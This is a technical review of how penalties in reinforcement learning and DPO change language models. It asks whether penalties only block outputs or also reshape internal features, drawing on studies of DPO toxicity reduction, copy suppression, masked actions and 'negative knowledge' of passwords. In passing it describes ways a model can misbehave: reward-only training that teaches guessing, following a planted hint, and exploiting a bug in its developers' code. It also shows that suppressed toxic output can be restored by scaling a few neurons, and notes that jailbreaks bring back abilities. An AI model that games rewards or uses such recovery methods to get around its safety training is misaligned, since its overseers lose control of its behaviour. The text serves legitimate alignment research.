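- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to the constant movement of probability away from likely tokens. This fits the third row of the opening table, where output 4 nearly doubles its share without being rewarded. If output 4 is a meaningless token, the wider distribution is worse. Entropy rises whether probability spreads to useful tokens or meaningless ones. Penalty-only training also scored highest on Tang and colleagues' measure of discovery, the share of a response's word sequences that the model had not produced before. That measure has the same limitation as entropy, because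 garbled text also contains new word sequences.

They then varied the weights of rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and validation accuracy was highest when rewards had half the weight of penalties. So they agree with Zhu and colleagues that penalties should get more weight than usual, but not that penalties alone are enough.

### What the threshold rule explains

Under the threshold rule, a single penalty on the top output spreads probability, while one on an unlikely output usually concentrates it. Tang and colleagues tested something close to this during training. They selected the 20% of tokens with the highest or the lowest probability and multiplied their advantages by 5 or 0.2. Stronger penalties on high-probability tokens raised entropy, and stronger penalties on low-probability tokens lowered it. Rewards had the opposite effect. These runs used the model's own samples, so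 squeezing is not limited to training on preference datasets.

When Tang and colleagues selected tokens by the entropy of the context instead, stronger penalties in low-entropy contexts made entropy fall faster. This seems to contradict the rule, since most tokens sampled in such contexts are the model's top choice, so the low-entropy group must overlap heavily with the high-probability group. But the low-entropy group also contains the rare tokens that were sampled despite their low probability. If the top token has 99%, a penalty on it lowers its logit by only 0.01·s, while a penalty on any other token lowers that token's logit by at least 0.99·s. A few such tokens could outweigh the rest, though Tang and colleagues did not examine this.

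A training method based on the high- and low-probability results doubles the weight of unlikely tokens in correct responses and of likely tokens in wrong ones. On Qwen3-8B-Base it averaged 48.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for DAPO. The best checkpoint was picked using the same five benchmarks, which inflates all the scores. The extra weight has to fade out during training because stronger penalties widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the software that generates responses and by the software that trains on them. A persistent gap can make training collapse.

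The rule may also reconcile the two sides, because on-policy penalties fall mostly on likely tokens, while a fixed dataset can penalize many unlikely ones. This is consistent with the difference between the DPO runs and the negative-only runs.

Counting how often each output is penalized gives only part of the answer, because the size of each update also matters. Suppose all four outputs in the example are wrong and the model receives a penalty for whichever one it samples. Output 1 is sampled 60% of the time, and its logit then falls by 0.4·s. In the other 40% of cases, its logit rises by 0.6·s. The average change is zero, as it is for every other output. To first order, the frequent penalties that spread probability cancel the rare ones that concentrate it, so penalizing samples from the current model does not by itself widen the distribution.

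Zhu and colleagues define reward-only training as raising the total probability of correct responses, and penalty-only training as lowering the total probability of incorrect ones. A similar cancellation makes their expected updates the same, because the two differ only in the choice of baseline.

Yet the two kinds of training produced models whose MATH scores differed by 5.7 points at k = 256. Something that the average leaves out must cause this gap, and there are at least two possibilities.

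One is the randomness of individual steps. Zhu and colleagues point out that penalty-only training stops updating on a problem once the model solves it every time. Reward-only training keeps reinforcing whichever correct answer the model samples. Those updates average to zero in the logits, but they still reduce output diversity. In the four-output example, if all outputs are correct, one reward with s = 1 lowers entropy from 1.03 to 0.96 on average. If all are wrong, one penalty lowers it to 0.99. Penalties therefore reduce entropy less in this example, but the calculation doesn't predict that they would hold it steady or raise it. GRPO also skips fully solved problems, and its entropy fell more slowly than with rewards alone.

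The other possible explanation is the form of the loss. Zhu and colleagues write their token-level loss with the probability of the sampled token instead of its logarithm, which multiplies the gradient by that probability, p_a. This factor cancels in GRPO. If their training code kept it, the penalties on unlikely tokens, which sharpen the distribution, would have been weaker. Penalty-only training would then preserve diversity largely because of the loss function.

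Neither candidate explains why the same penalties improve one model and make another produce garbled text, or why GRPO widens the reach of a 7-billion-parameter model but narrows that of a smaller one. The threshold rule covers one context at a time, but a real network uses the same parameters in every context, so penalizing a token in one wrong solution also changes probabilities in contexts that never occurred in that solution. How far that change extends depends on how the penalty affects both the hidden states and the output layer.

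## The view that a penalty blocks the output and leaves the features in place

On this view, a penalty stops a feature from producing an output, but the network still computes the feature. One argument for this is that the training signal fades once the output becomes rare, leaving little pressure to change earlier layers. Another is that a small change is enough to suppress an output, so a large one is not needed.

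### The signal fades with the output

Suppose a context has two possible outputs and the model trains on its own samples. Output a earns 0 and the other output earns 1. Let p be the probability of a and η the learning rate. By the expected-update formula, each step lowers a's logit by ηp(1 − p) on average and raises the other logit by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by

2ηp(1 − p)

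The factor p comes from sampling, because the model can receive a penalty for a only when it produces a. In terms of probability, p changes by about −2ηp²(1 − p)² per step. Once p is small, the last factor is close to one, and each step adds about 2η to 1/p. After t steps, therefore,

p ≈ 1 / (2ηt)

The probability falls roughly as one over the number of steps. With more than two outputs, the 2 becomes a number between 1 and 2 that depends on how evenly the other outputs share the probability. The table shows the two-output case with a learning rate of 0.1.

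| Probability of a | Logit gap | Steps needed | Widening of the gap per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 66 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 541 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 5,064 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 50,087 | 0.00002 |

Each further tenfold reduction in p, the probability of the mistake, takes about ten times as many steps. Backpropagation computes the update for an earlier layer by multiplying the gradient at the logits by the sensitivity of the logits to that layer's parameters, so the factor p appears in the expected update of every parameter in the network. If the sensitivities stay the same, the expected update to an early layer from this context is about 25 times smaller at p = 1% than at p = 50%. Once the model rarely makes the mistake, the updates are too small to do much to remove the features behind it.

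GRPO penalizes errors more heavily as they become rarer, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. For single-token answers, once a group of G responses seldom contains more than one error, the expected push is √(G − 1) times larger than in the formula above, or 7.9 times for a group of 64. The probability then falls faster, but still in proportion to one over the number of steps.

The optimizer also affects the size of the steps. Two common optimizers, Adam and RMSprop, divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If every gradient shrank at the same rate, the steps would hardly shrink. In practice, other prompts in the batch keep this average up, so the penalty's share of the update still fades.

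The argument limits how long a penalty keeps changing the network, but it doesn't establish where in the network the changes occur. In the table, half of the gap's total change happens in the first 1% of the steps. During those steps the signal is strong and reaches both the early and late layers.

### A small change is enough

The argument from sufficiency, that changing the output layer alone can suppress an answer, fills part of this gap. In the multiple-choice model that follows a false hint, the last hidden state is (2, 1), where the second number signals the hint, and C's row of the output layer is (0, 3). C's logit has to fall from 3 to 0 for the model to answer B 79% of the time. The smallest change to C's row that achieves this is adding (−1.2, −0.6), which gives (−1.2, 2.4). Gradient steps on that row move it in this direction because the gradient of a logit with respect to its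 row is the hidden state.

The new row keeps four fifths of its original weight on the hint. Most of the reduction came through the first number because it was larger. If the model later sees a hint on a question where its own working points to no answer, the hidden state is (0, 1) and C's logit is 2.4. The model then answers C 85% of the time, compared with 91% before the penalties. Training fixed the behaviour in the context it covered but left the hint detector and most of its connection to C in place.

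The feature that signals the hint may also serve another output, such as the answer to "Does this question contain a hint?" If the earlier layers stopped computing it, the model would lose that ability too. Training therefore favors keeping the feature, but only if something in the training preserves the other output. Some methods add a penalty for moving the model's output distribution away from the original model's, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Without such a penalty or prompts that use the other output, no part of the objective favors keeping the feature. The blocking view then has to rely on the weaker claim that no part of the objective favors removing it either.

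### Toxic text after DPO

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of these ideas. It used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer transformer, less toxic. Each layer of a transformer adds vectors to the hidden state. Some of these vectors come from the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has 4,096 neurons in this model. Each neuron's activation depends on how closely the hidden state matches its key vector, and the neuron adds its value vector to the hidden state in proportion to that activation.

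Lee and colleagues first looked for the parts of the untrained model that produce toxic text. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden states separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy, and they used the direction it learned as their measure of toxicity. They then found the neurons whose value vectors align most closely with that direction. One in layer 19 raises the logits of swear words, and one in layer 12 raises the logits of words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting the layer-19 value vector from the last hidden state lowered this to 0.305.

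They built 24,576 training pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's own most likely one. They generated the rejected one by using their probe to steer GPT-2's activations towards toxicity. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

DPO barely changed the weights. All the parameters, including the value vectors of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons fired less, because tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to a shift of the hidden state away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. This shift was similar across prompts, and Lee and colleagues call it an offset. They conclude that DPO bypasses the capability for toxic text but doesn't remove it.

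To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, slightly above its original value, and the model's fit to ordinary text stayed the same. The value vectors in the trained model can therefore still produce toxic text, but it is less clear whether they do so in the same way as before. Lee and colleagues attribute the recovery to scaling enlarging the region of hidden states in which a neuron fires. Under their formula, which omits bias terms, scaling leaves that region unchanged and makes the neuron write ten times as strongly within it. Applying the same scaling to the original GPT-2 would show how much of the recovery comes from this amplification alone.

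### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a follow-up that Lee also worked on. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from toxic neurons. In the original model, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO and recorded how far toxicity fell. If DPO worked mainly by quieting the toxic neurons, quieting only those neurons should reproduce most of its effect.

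The table gives their results. Its toxicity scores come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the values for GPT-2 differ between the two papers.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of the reduction from the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
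| Share from neurons that promote recognizably toxic words | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Toxicity with four neuron groups set to their values after DPO | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Toxicity after direct edits of 1% to 55% of the neurons | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The toxic neurons account for at most about a quarter of the reduction in toxicity, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that write less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. Changing all four groups together reduces toxicity about as much as DPO does, or more.

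The four groups together contain more than half of all the neurons, too many to be a compact mechanism. Yang and colleagues also chose them by their effect, keeping only neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO. They report that activation fell in neurons pointing towards toxicity and rose in neurons pointing away from it, but this follows almost entirely from the selection. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's alignment with toxicity and its change in activation is close to zero (0.001 to 0.004), and 42% to 48% of neurons write more toxicity after DPO than before. The overall reduction is the small difference left after these increases and decreases mostly cancel.

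This supports the sufficiency argument better than the original account does. The last row of the table comes from an experiment without any training. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that lowers toxicity. This matched or beat DPO on all four models, though the output matched real text somewhat less well. If changes of 1% are enough, training does not need to make a large change anywhere.

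Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model might bring them back. They infer this from how thinly the changes are spread. Their experiments alter the original model's activations and don't try to undo DPO in the trained model, so Lee and colleagues' scaling of seven neurons remains the direct test.

### What the DPO studies leave open

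The studies show that a network can lose a behaviour while keeping almost all of its weights, but several aspects of the experiments limit what this implies about penalties.

DPO pairs every penalty with an equally strong reward, so the reduction could come largely from GPT-2's harmless continuations becoming more likely. Separating the two effects would require a run with only the penalties, like the runs Zhu and colleagues did on mathematics problems. The rejected texts also came from a steered model, so DPO penalized text that the unsteered GPT-2 might rarely write.

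The fading-signal argument doesn't apply to these runs either. The fixed dataset in DPO keeps supplying the rejected responses however unlikely they become, and the push against them fades slowly. Both studies set β to 0.1, and at that value the factor 1 − a in the DPO gradient (where a is the sigmoid's value) falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only after the difference in log-probability between the two responses has grown by 22. The studies therefore provide evidence about sufficiency but little about fading.

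The near-identical weights are also partly a result of the training settings. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and batches of four pairs, so 6,000 pairs amount to about 1,500 steps. RMSprop moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so even if every step went in the same direction, a weight would move by only about 0.0015.

Above all, similar weights do not imply similar activations. For example, a neuron's key vector might have 1,024 entries of size 0.1, and the hidden state might have entries of size 1. If each entry of the key vector changes by 0.001, with the sign that raises the inner product, the inner product rises by about 1. If these changes are unrelated to the original entries, the cosine similarity with the old key vector stays at about 0.99995. Raising a logit by the same amount would multiply an output's odds by about 2.7. Similarly, in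 the toxicity studies, Mistral's value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 while activations shifted by 17% on average.

Lee and colleagues showed that the model kept the weights it uses to write toxic text. But the hidden states, which carry the features, did change, because the toxic neurons added less of the toxic direction to them on the same prompts. Something may be blocking the signal just before it reaches the toxic neurons, or the feature itself may be weaker. We can't determine which from the similarity between weights.

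### A head that lowers what other heads copy

The clearest example of a block comes from pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Pretraining involves no penalties, but each update that raises the correct token's logit also pushes down the logits of the other tokens, most strongly that of a wrong token the model confidently predicts.

Besides the MLP, each transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one head in the 11th of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. When the text reads "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering that word's logit, which raises the probability of "war".

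McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the weights. When they gave the head a single predicted token as its query, it attended most strongly to that same token for 96% of the vocabulary. In 85% of cases, the token it attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

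The head works alongside the copying and depends on it, because the prediction to be copied directs the head's attention. McDougall and colleagues also tested the model on sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, and should end with the other's name. When they removed three heads that copy names to the output, the suppressing heads suppressed less because there was less to suppress, and two of them accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the missing heads. The feature and the block therefore coexist in this finished model.

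Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, traced how such a block develops during training. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is Mary. Early in training, the models tend to rank the repeated name above the correct one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher in only 32% of such sentences. A set of attention heads was already copying the repeated name. When the researchers changed the name these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name.

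The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model did almost nothing at that point. It gave 0.9% of its attention to the second mention of the name and lowered the name's logit by about 0.03. By the end of training, it gave the second mention 93% of its attention and lowered the logit by 6.2.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's parameters into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The share of correct choices rose from 32% to 69%. This one head closed 35% of the gap between the step-2,000 model and the finished model, measured by the difference between the two names' logits. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in the model with 410 million parameters and 41% in the model with 1 billion. One component can thus reverse a preference while the parts that produce it stay unchanged, which is the point of the sufficiency argument.

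The transplant leaves the copying heads untouched by design, so it can't show that training would also leave them unchanged. During actual training, suppression developed, but the copying heads changed too. Their harmful effect became much smaller, and in the released model with 160 million parameters they eventually helped the correct answer. The claim that copying and suppression coexist therefore rests on McDougall and colleagues' evidence from a finished model, and neither study involves a reinforcement-learning penalty.

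### What the view predicts

The view has a strong and a weak version, which differ on which layers change. In the strong version, most of the change is in the output layer and the last few layers, and the earlier layers stay as they were. Lee and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Jain and others, in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks added localized "wrappers" in late layers. They suspect that a KL term, which that experiment lacked, spreads the change across layers. In the weak version, the block can be in any layer, as long as the information behind the behaviour survives. The DPO studies fit only the weak version, since the offset came from many layers.

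If this view is right, probes should still be able to decode a feature after the penalty has suppressed the output, at least in the layers before the block. A linear probe trained on the original model might still misclassify many of the penalized model's hidden states, because an offset like the one in GPT-2 moves them all in much the same direction. This can push them across the probe's threshold without changing the differences between them. A new linear probe, or the old one with its threshold adjusted, should then do as well as before. If even flexible probes trained on the new hidden states fail, the feature is probably gone and the view is wrong for that case.

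If this view is right, a few later training examples that reward the output should quickly restore the behaviour. Training on something else could also weaken the block by accident, because the penalties exert almost no pressure once the output is rare. While on-policy penalties continue, the behaviour should stay rare, because the penalties strengthen in proportion to the output's probability if it starts to return. The block should become vulnerable to this weakening when the penalties stop.

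## The view that a penalty also changes the features

Because a network uses the same parameters in every context, penalizing an output in one context can also make it less likely in another where it would be right. To produce the output there again, the network has to tell the contexts apart, which may require different features. Another argument is that a network must recognize a particular output to make it unlikely, and may later use what it has learned from the penalty for something else.

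### Eroding, separating and sharpening

There are three changes to tell apart. In the multiple-choice model, one number in h is 1 when the prompt contains a planted hint and 0 otherwise. Penalties on the hinted answer could change this feature as follows:

- Eroding means that the feature carries less information. The number might fall from 1 to 0.05 for prompts with a hint, until noise in the activations hides it.
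- Separating means that contexts with similar hidden states get different ones. Suppose the number is also 1 when the prompt contains a correct worked solution that ends in C. If the rest of h is the same too, no output layer can make C unlikely after the hint and likely after the solution. An earlier layer first has to represent the two prompts differently.
- Sharpening means that the network represents what it should avoid more precisely. The number might at first respond to "the answer is C" but miss the same hint in a code comment. Penalties on answers copied from comments could teach the network to detect both.

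Only eroding moves the model towards removing information about the hint from its hidden states. Separating and sharpening increase that information, even if the model never gives the hinted answer again.

### How a penalty reaches states the agent has not visited

Many games have actions that work only in certain states, such as opening a door. Trainers often use action masking, which sets the probability of invalid actions to zero, so the agent never samples them and training never updates them. Without masking, an agent that tries to open a door in an empty corridor wastes a turn and gets less reward than it would have with a useful action. The advantage is therefore negative, and the update is a penalty even if the game's own reward is zero.

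Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse how these penalties affect the same action in a state where it is valid. They call the effect valid action suppression. Let x be a state, h(x) the last hidden state at x, and w_a the output layer's row for action a. Let x* be a state that the agent has not yet reached and in which a is valid. Their theorem has two conditions.

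The first is a dominance gap. In every visited state, a is invalid and its expected return is lower than the best valid action's by some positive margin, so its advantage is negative.

The second is feature alignment:

h(x*) · E[ c(x) h(x) ] > 0, with c(x) = π(a | x) · |advantage of a in x|

E averages over visited states, and c(x) measures how strongly training pushes a down in state x. The condition therefore holds if the hidden state at x* points at least partly in the same direction as the hidden states where the penalties occur.

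With learning rate η, an average step changes the row w_a by −η E[c(x) h(x)]. This lowers a's logit at x* by η h(x*) · E[c(x) h(x)], although the agent has never been there. Let D be the sum of these drops over all steps so far. The changes to all the rows add up to zero, so the other logits at x* rise by D in total. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum in the softmax denominator then can't fall below its starting value. If all n actions started with equal probability, it follows that

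π(a | x*) ≤ e^(−D) / n

With 43 actions, a starts at about 2.3%. Once D reaches 5.5, its probability at x* is below 0.01%.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe this suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the exponent is D, which grows more and more slowly because each step's contribution contains the factor π(a | x), and training lowers that factor. If x* and the visited states have the same hidden state, the bound falls no faster than roughly one over the number of steps, as in the earlier calculation for two outputs.

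They also prove a lower limit on the probability when training includes an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the distribution spread out. With the settings for their largest network and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is e^(−500,000), which is too small to offer any practical protection. The proof also applies the bonus at x*, although they assume that training collects no updates there.

The theorem assumes fixed features, so only the output layer changes. It describes a block that extends too far, and the overlap between hidden states determines how far. As with the squeezing effect, the choice of baseline determines how much of the average drop comes from penalties on a.

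### Why overlap creates pressure to separate

Training pushes the features to change when the agent reaches x* and the action is useful there. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) in the corridor and (0.8, 0.6) at the door, and penalties have changed the row for "open door" to (−5, 0). The logit is then −5 in the corridor and −4 at the door. To raise it to 2 at the door without changing it in the corridor, training has to change the row to (−5, 10). If the hidden state at the door were (0, 1), the row (−5, 2) would be enough. If it were (0.99, 0.14), almost the same as in the corridor, the second entry would have to be about 50.

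Penalties therefore force the network to separate the hidden states of two contexts only if those states are identical. But the more the states overlap, the larger the action's output-layer row must be to distinguish them, and the more a reward at the door also raises the action's probability in the corridor. Gradients also reach the hidden states, where penalties in the corridor and rewards at the door push in opposite directions along the action's row. Moving the states apart reduces this interference.

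### The tests in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in two grid-based games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are valid in a typical state. The action "descend" works only on a ladder leading down, and only after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. In the MiniHack task, an agent with 11 actions has to cross several rooms, and "open door" works only next to a closed door. They trained PPO agents with and without masking for a billion frames in Craftax and 200 million in MiniHack, using four random seeds.

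Without masking, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. "Open door" fell from 9% to below 0.1%. With masking, both actions had probabilities of about 50% to 100% in valid states. Some of that difference comes from the mask removing most of the competing actions from the softmax, so the fall below the starting value is better evidence of suppression than the comparison with masking.

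The suppression was temporary, however, and agents learned to descend once they reached ladders often enough. With the largest network, the final Craftax score was 43.9 without masking and 45.6 with it. On a smaller version of Craftax, the unmasked agent scored 19.2 and the masked agent 18.9.

The hidden-state measurements are more relevant to whether features change. Zabounidis and colleagues computed the correlation between the network's activations in states where an action was valid and in states where it wasn't, with 1 meaning that the two patterns match. With masking, the correlation stayed between 0.8 and 1.0 throughout training. Without masking, it fell to about 0.3 for "descend". The masked agent never receives an update on an invalid action, so the comparison suggests that such updates can reshape the layers that compute h, which is the change called separating above.

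Zabounidis and colleagues call the separation a "byproduct of policy collapse." They argue that the hidden states differ because the policy has already suppressed the action, not because the network has learned when the action is valid.

One of their additional experiments points to a different order of events. In a run without masking, the probability of "descend" first fell below 0.1%. Between 125 and 150 million frames it jumped above 10%, while the correlation fell from about 0.75 to about 0.3. The hidden states separated as the action recovered, as the argument from overlap would predict. But this run also trained a classifier on the same network to predict which actions were valid, and the classifier's gradient pushes valid and invalid states apart directly. We would need the same timeline from a run without the classifier to know whether penalties and rewards are enough to separate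 the states.

An unmasked agent that rarely descends also sees different states from a masked agent that descends often, and this alone could change the correlation. A high correlation doesn't mean that the network can't distinguish the states, because two activation patterns can be nearly the same and still differ consistently in one direction that a linear probe could detect. The masked agents' score of −0.9 in Craftax after the mask was removed doesn't show that the information was missing either. The mask had always blocked invalid actions during training, so the agents never learned to avoid them.

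Separation doesn't require penalties. Masked agents that also had to predict which actions were valid reached a correlation of about 0.4. With the largest network, they scored 48.8 in Craftax, compared with 45.6 for masking alone.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. "Descend" is invalid almost everywhere, so nearly every update on it pushes the same way. In a language model, most tokens occur in both good and bad responses, so rewards in some contexts offset penalties in others. A phrase that appears only in penalized responses gets no offsetting rewards, which makes it closer to the "Descend" case.

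### Passwords that the model learned in order to avoid them

The other argument is that a network may need to know about something to avoid it. Suppose a model exploits a bug in its developers' code, and they penalize the transcript. The model might memorize the bug so as not to use it again. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, called this "negative knowledge" and tested whether a model can use it in another context.

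A specific penalty has to teach the model something. To lower the probability of a password's fifth token only after its first four, a network must recognize those four tokens and associate them with the fifth. It would need the same association to produce the password. Roger notes that a user who can see the logits could extract such a password by looking for tokens with abnormally low scores.

In the experiment, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters had to predict passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 26. A prompt began with either "regular" or "reverse". There were 2,560 passwords that the model should never produce after "regular", and each appeared 60 times in training. Training then had three phases:

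1. Roger trained the model to predict random passwords after "regular", until it gave each token about the chance probability of 1 in 26.
2. He used DPO with a fresh random password as the preferred response and one of the 2,560 as the rejected one, again after "regular". The weights in the second half of the network were frozen.
3. He trained the model to produce 95% of the 2,560 passwords after "reverse", while the training from the first two phases continued.

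The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, are the test. The model saw them in training only as rejected responses. Because the passwords are random, the other 95% contain no information about them. If the model gives these 128 passwords a higher probability than chance after "reverse", it must have learned them from the penalties.

The probability of the password tokens rose only slightly, to 13% above chance averaged over eight seeds (p < 0.0003). This metric is an average over tokens, so the probability of a typical token rose from about 3.8% to 4.3%, although the abstract describes the result as guessing passwords 13% more often. A whole password of 16 tokens became about seven times as likely as chance, which is still far too unlikely for the model to write it out in practice.

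The effect was also temporary. Roger reports the highest value reached during the third phase and hopes future work will find a setup in which the model settles into using negative knowledge instead of "just passing through it". Reporting the maximum favours a positive result, but random passwords scored slightly below chance on the same measure, so this choice doesn't explain the rise.

The result depends on several conditions. It held for only some of the Pythia models and only when the test passwords made up less than 25% of the total. It also needed the "regular" and "reverse" prefixes and the freeze. The freeze matters most for the dispute between the two views. Without it, the test passwords never rose above chance. Roger's explanation is that a network free to change every layer may store the passwords in the output layer, where later training can't reuse them in other contexts. (One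 sentence in the results says that he froze the first half, but this doesn't fit the explanation or the description of the method.)

With the late layers frozen, the penalties had to act on earlier layers, where they created a representation of the passwords that the network had lacked entirely. This is an extreme form of sharpening. But the penalties failed to do this without the freeze, as the blocking view, at least in its strong version, would lead us to expect. Roger expects the freeze to matter less in much larger networks, but he did not test this.

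Another limitation is the training method, DPO, which Roger chose because training by sampling would take much longer. He expects long sampling runs to give the same results, but an on-policy method can penalize only what the model samples, and the chance of sampling a particular password is about 1 in 4 × 10²². On-policy penalties could teach a model about a bug it has found and keeps exploiting, but not about text it would never write.

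### How readers interpreted the experiment

Roger also published the work on LessWrong as *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, and the discussion there is mostly about what the model had learned. One reader suggested that it learns a list of things to avoid saying rather than an instruction not to say them, which could make the whole list easier to call up. Another pointed out that training that raised the probability of 95% of the passwords also raised the probability of the rest, as in earlier work on out-of-context meta-learning, where a model learns from some documents how to use the information in others. Roger agreed that the technique was the same.

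A third reader asked about the mechanism. The paper includes a diagram of a possible circuit in which one part of the network stores the password and another raises or lowers the probability of the password's tokens, depending on the prefix. Roger replied that he wouldn't bet on anything that precise, because such a circuit would recover all the penalized passwords perfectly and the real model didn't. The two prefixes provide a direction in the hidden space that could act as the switch, but he doubted that the network multiplies the stored password by it. He thought the small effect might be "leakage" from the 95% into nearby dimensions, and recommended much shorter passwords to anyone who wanted to look inside the network.

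Roger also separates the result from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its training discouraged. Jailbreaks usually bring back abilities from pretraining, so they show that a penalty left an ability in place, not that it added one. For the same reason, he doesn't count the experiment as evidence for the Waluigi effect, the hypothesis that teaching a model to follow a rule makes the model more likely to break that rule.

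### Later work on learning from what to avoid

No direct replication seems to have appeared. In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* offered a new interpretation. It defines a persona as a group of tendencies that occur together, so that training on some of them brings out the others. On this interpretation, the DPO phase created a persona that writes the penalized passwords, and the third phase elicited it. This would explain why training on some passwords affected the rest, but it fits less well with the size of the effect, since training on 95% of the penalized passwords raised the others by only half a percentage point per token.

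Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested a related question without using penalties. The study fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on insecure code, which some training sets presented as correct and others wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model wrote insecure code in 83.3% of its answers after training on the code presented as correct and in 76.7% after training on the code with warnings, compared with 16.7% without fine-tuning. All the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests there may have been only 30 answers per condition, too few to rule out a moderate protective effect from the warnings.

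Training used ordinary next-token prediction, so every update made the insecure code more likely, and the warning was just more text to predict. The result bears on whether a network represents avoiding something separately from doing it, but it is not evidence about negative updates. Enkhbayar examined another small model, Gemma-2-2B, with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at a time. One feature associated with running code was about equally active whether or not the insecure code came with a warning, and much weaker for secure code. If penalized and permitted uses share features like this one, knowledge a model acquires to avoid something would be easier to reuse.

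Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, come closest to showing sharpening in a realistic task. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers. They then chose the answer with the highest log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second. On a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% without fine-tuning and 66% after training on correct answers alone. Subtracting the log-likelihood under the copy trained on wrong answers raised this to 81%. Most of the gain came within a few hundred examples, and going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added almost 15 points.

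Plausible wrong answers helped more than irrelevant ones. The copy trained only on wrong answers also gave correct answers a lower likelihood, although it had never trained on them. Training on correct answers barely lowered the likelihood of plausible errors. A few hundred errors can therefore make a model much better at distinguishing correct answers from nearly correct ones.

The second copy learned by making wrong answers more likely, which isn't a negative update. The minus sign entered only when the scores were combined. Hamdan and Yuret doubt that a few hundred wrong answers could teach the model much about the test questions, and conclude that the knowledge was already there. If so, training made an existing feature easier to use rather than sharpening it. The second copy may also have learned to recognize the style of wrong answers instead of their content. This is a particular concern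 for HellaSwag, their other benchmark, where the wrong options are machine-written and accuracy rose from 83% to 96%.

None of these experiments shows a penalty eroding a feature. The toxicity work on GPT-2 and the small networks that Samanta and colleagues trained come closest, but neither shows that the feature's information was gone. The evidence for this view is mostly about penalties that add information, so it is a poor basis for claiming that penalties remove unwanted abilities.

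### What the view predicts

The three kinds of change lead to different predictions.

| Change | Layers | New probe, compared with one on the original model | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eroding | The layers that compute the feature change | Reads the feature less accurately | Rewards restore the output slowly |
| Separating | Layers before the output layer change | Tells the two contexts apart more accurately | Rewards in one context leave the output rare in the other |
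| Sharpening | Layers early enough for other outputs to use the result change | Reads the avoided output more accurately | Rewards for some avoided outputs bring back others |

The view is wrong for ordinary training, with no frozen weights, if only the output layer and the last few layers change. Changes in earlier layers would not be enough to confirm it, since the weak version of the blocking view allows them too. Testing whether the information in the hidden states has changed requires comparing a probe on the penalized model with the same kind of probe on the original. Under the blocking view, the two probes should be equally accurate. Higher accuracy after the penalties would be evidence that they separate or sharpen the features, and lower accuracy would be evidence that they erode them.

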